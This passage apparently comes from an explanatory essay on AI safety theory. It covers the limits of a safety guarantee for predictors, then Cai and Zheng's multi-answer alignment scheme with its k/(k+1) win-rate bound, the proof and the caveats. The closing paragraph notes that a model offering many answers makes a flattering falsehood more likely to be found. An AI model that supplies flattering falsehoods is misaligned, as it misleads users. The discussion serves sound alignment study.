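The safety argument does not cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also omits hazards that the posterior misses, because the theorem defines dangerous predictors in terms of the posterior. Suppose a drug has a fatal side effect in 1 patient in 100, but the posterior, given the available data, puts the risk at one in a million. A perfectly trained predictor would output that figure and count as safe. More computing power would bring an imperfectly trained predictor closer to the same wrong figure.

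The argument also doesn't cover misuse or the safety of agents that people build around the predictor. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* treats the risk that someone adds such an agent as a governance problem, which no theorem about training can solve.

### Letting the user choose

A different use of computing power comes with an exact rate. In the scheme of Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, a language model gives k answers to each prompt and the user picks a favourite. The model wins against a rival that gives one answer if the user likes at least one of the k answers as much as the rival's. The best win rate that any method can guarantee, whatever the users' preferences, is

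k/(k + 1).

The rate is 0.5 for one answer, 0.9 for nine and 0.99 for 99. It approaches 1, but each further tenfold cut in the losses takes about ten times as many answers.

The proof uses a game in which k + 1 players each propose an answer, and the player whose answer the user likes best wins. If all the players draw their answers from the same distribution, then by symmetry each has at most a 1/(k + 1) chance of winning outright. At an equilibrium, no player can improve their chances by changing their answer, so a rival who faces the other k players wins at most that often, whatever answer the rival gives.

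Ordinary preference training can waste the extra answers. If 51 per cent of users prefer A and 49 per cent prefer B, a method that looks for the best single answer always gives A. Nine samples are then all A, and they lose to B 49 per cent of the time. If the method instead gave A or B with equal probability, 99.8 per cent of sets of nine would include B.

The policy also has to be trained for the number of answers it will give. Cai and Zheng prove that a policy with the optimal guarantee for nine answers guarantees 0.9 if it gives nine or more, but only 0.3 if it gives three. Raising the guarantee above 0.9 requires a different policy as well as more answers. The training method they analyse has to keep its past policies and needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds to get within ε of the optimal rate. They haven't yet tested the scheme on language models.

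The guarantee applies when k answers compete with one. If the rival also draws nine independent answers from a single policy, the best guarantee for nine answers is 0.5 again. The guarantee also assumes that users, or a program acting for them, reliably find their favourite answer, which is difficult when there are 99 to read. That favourite may be false or harmful. If users prefer a flattering falsehood to the truth, offering more answers makes them more likely to find one.
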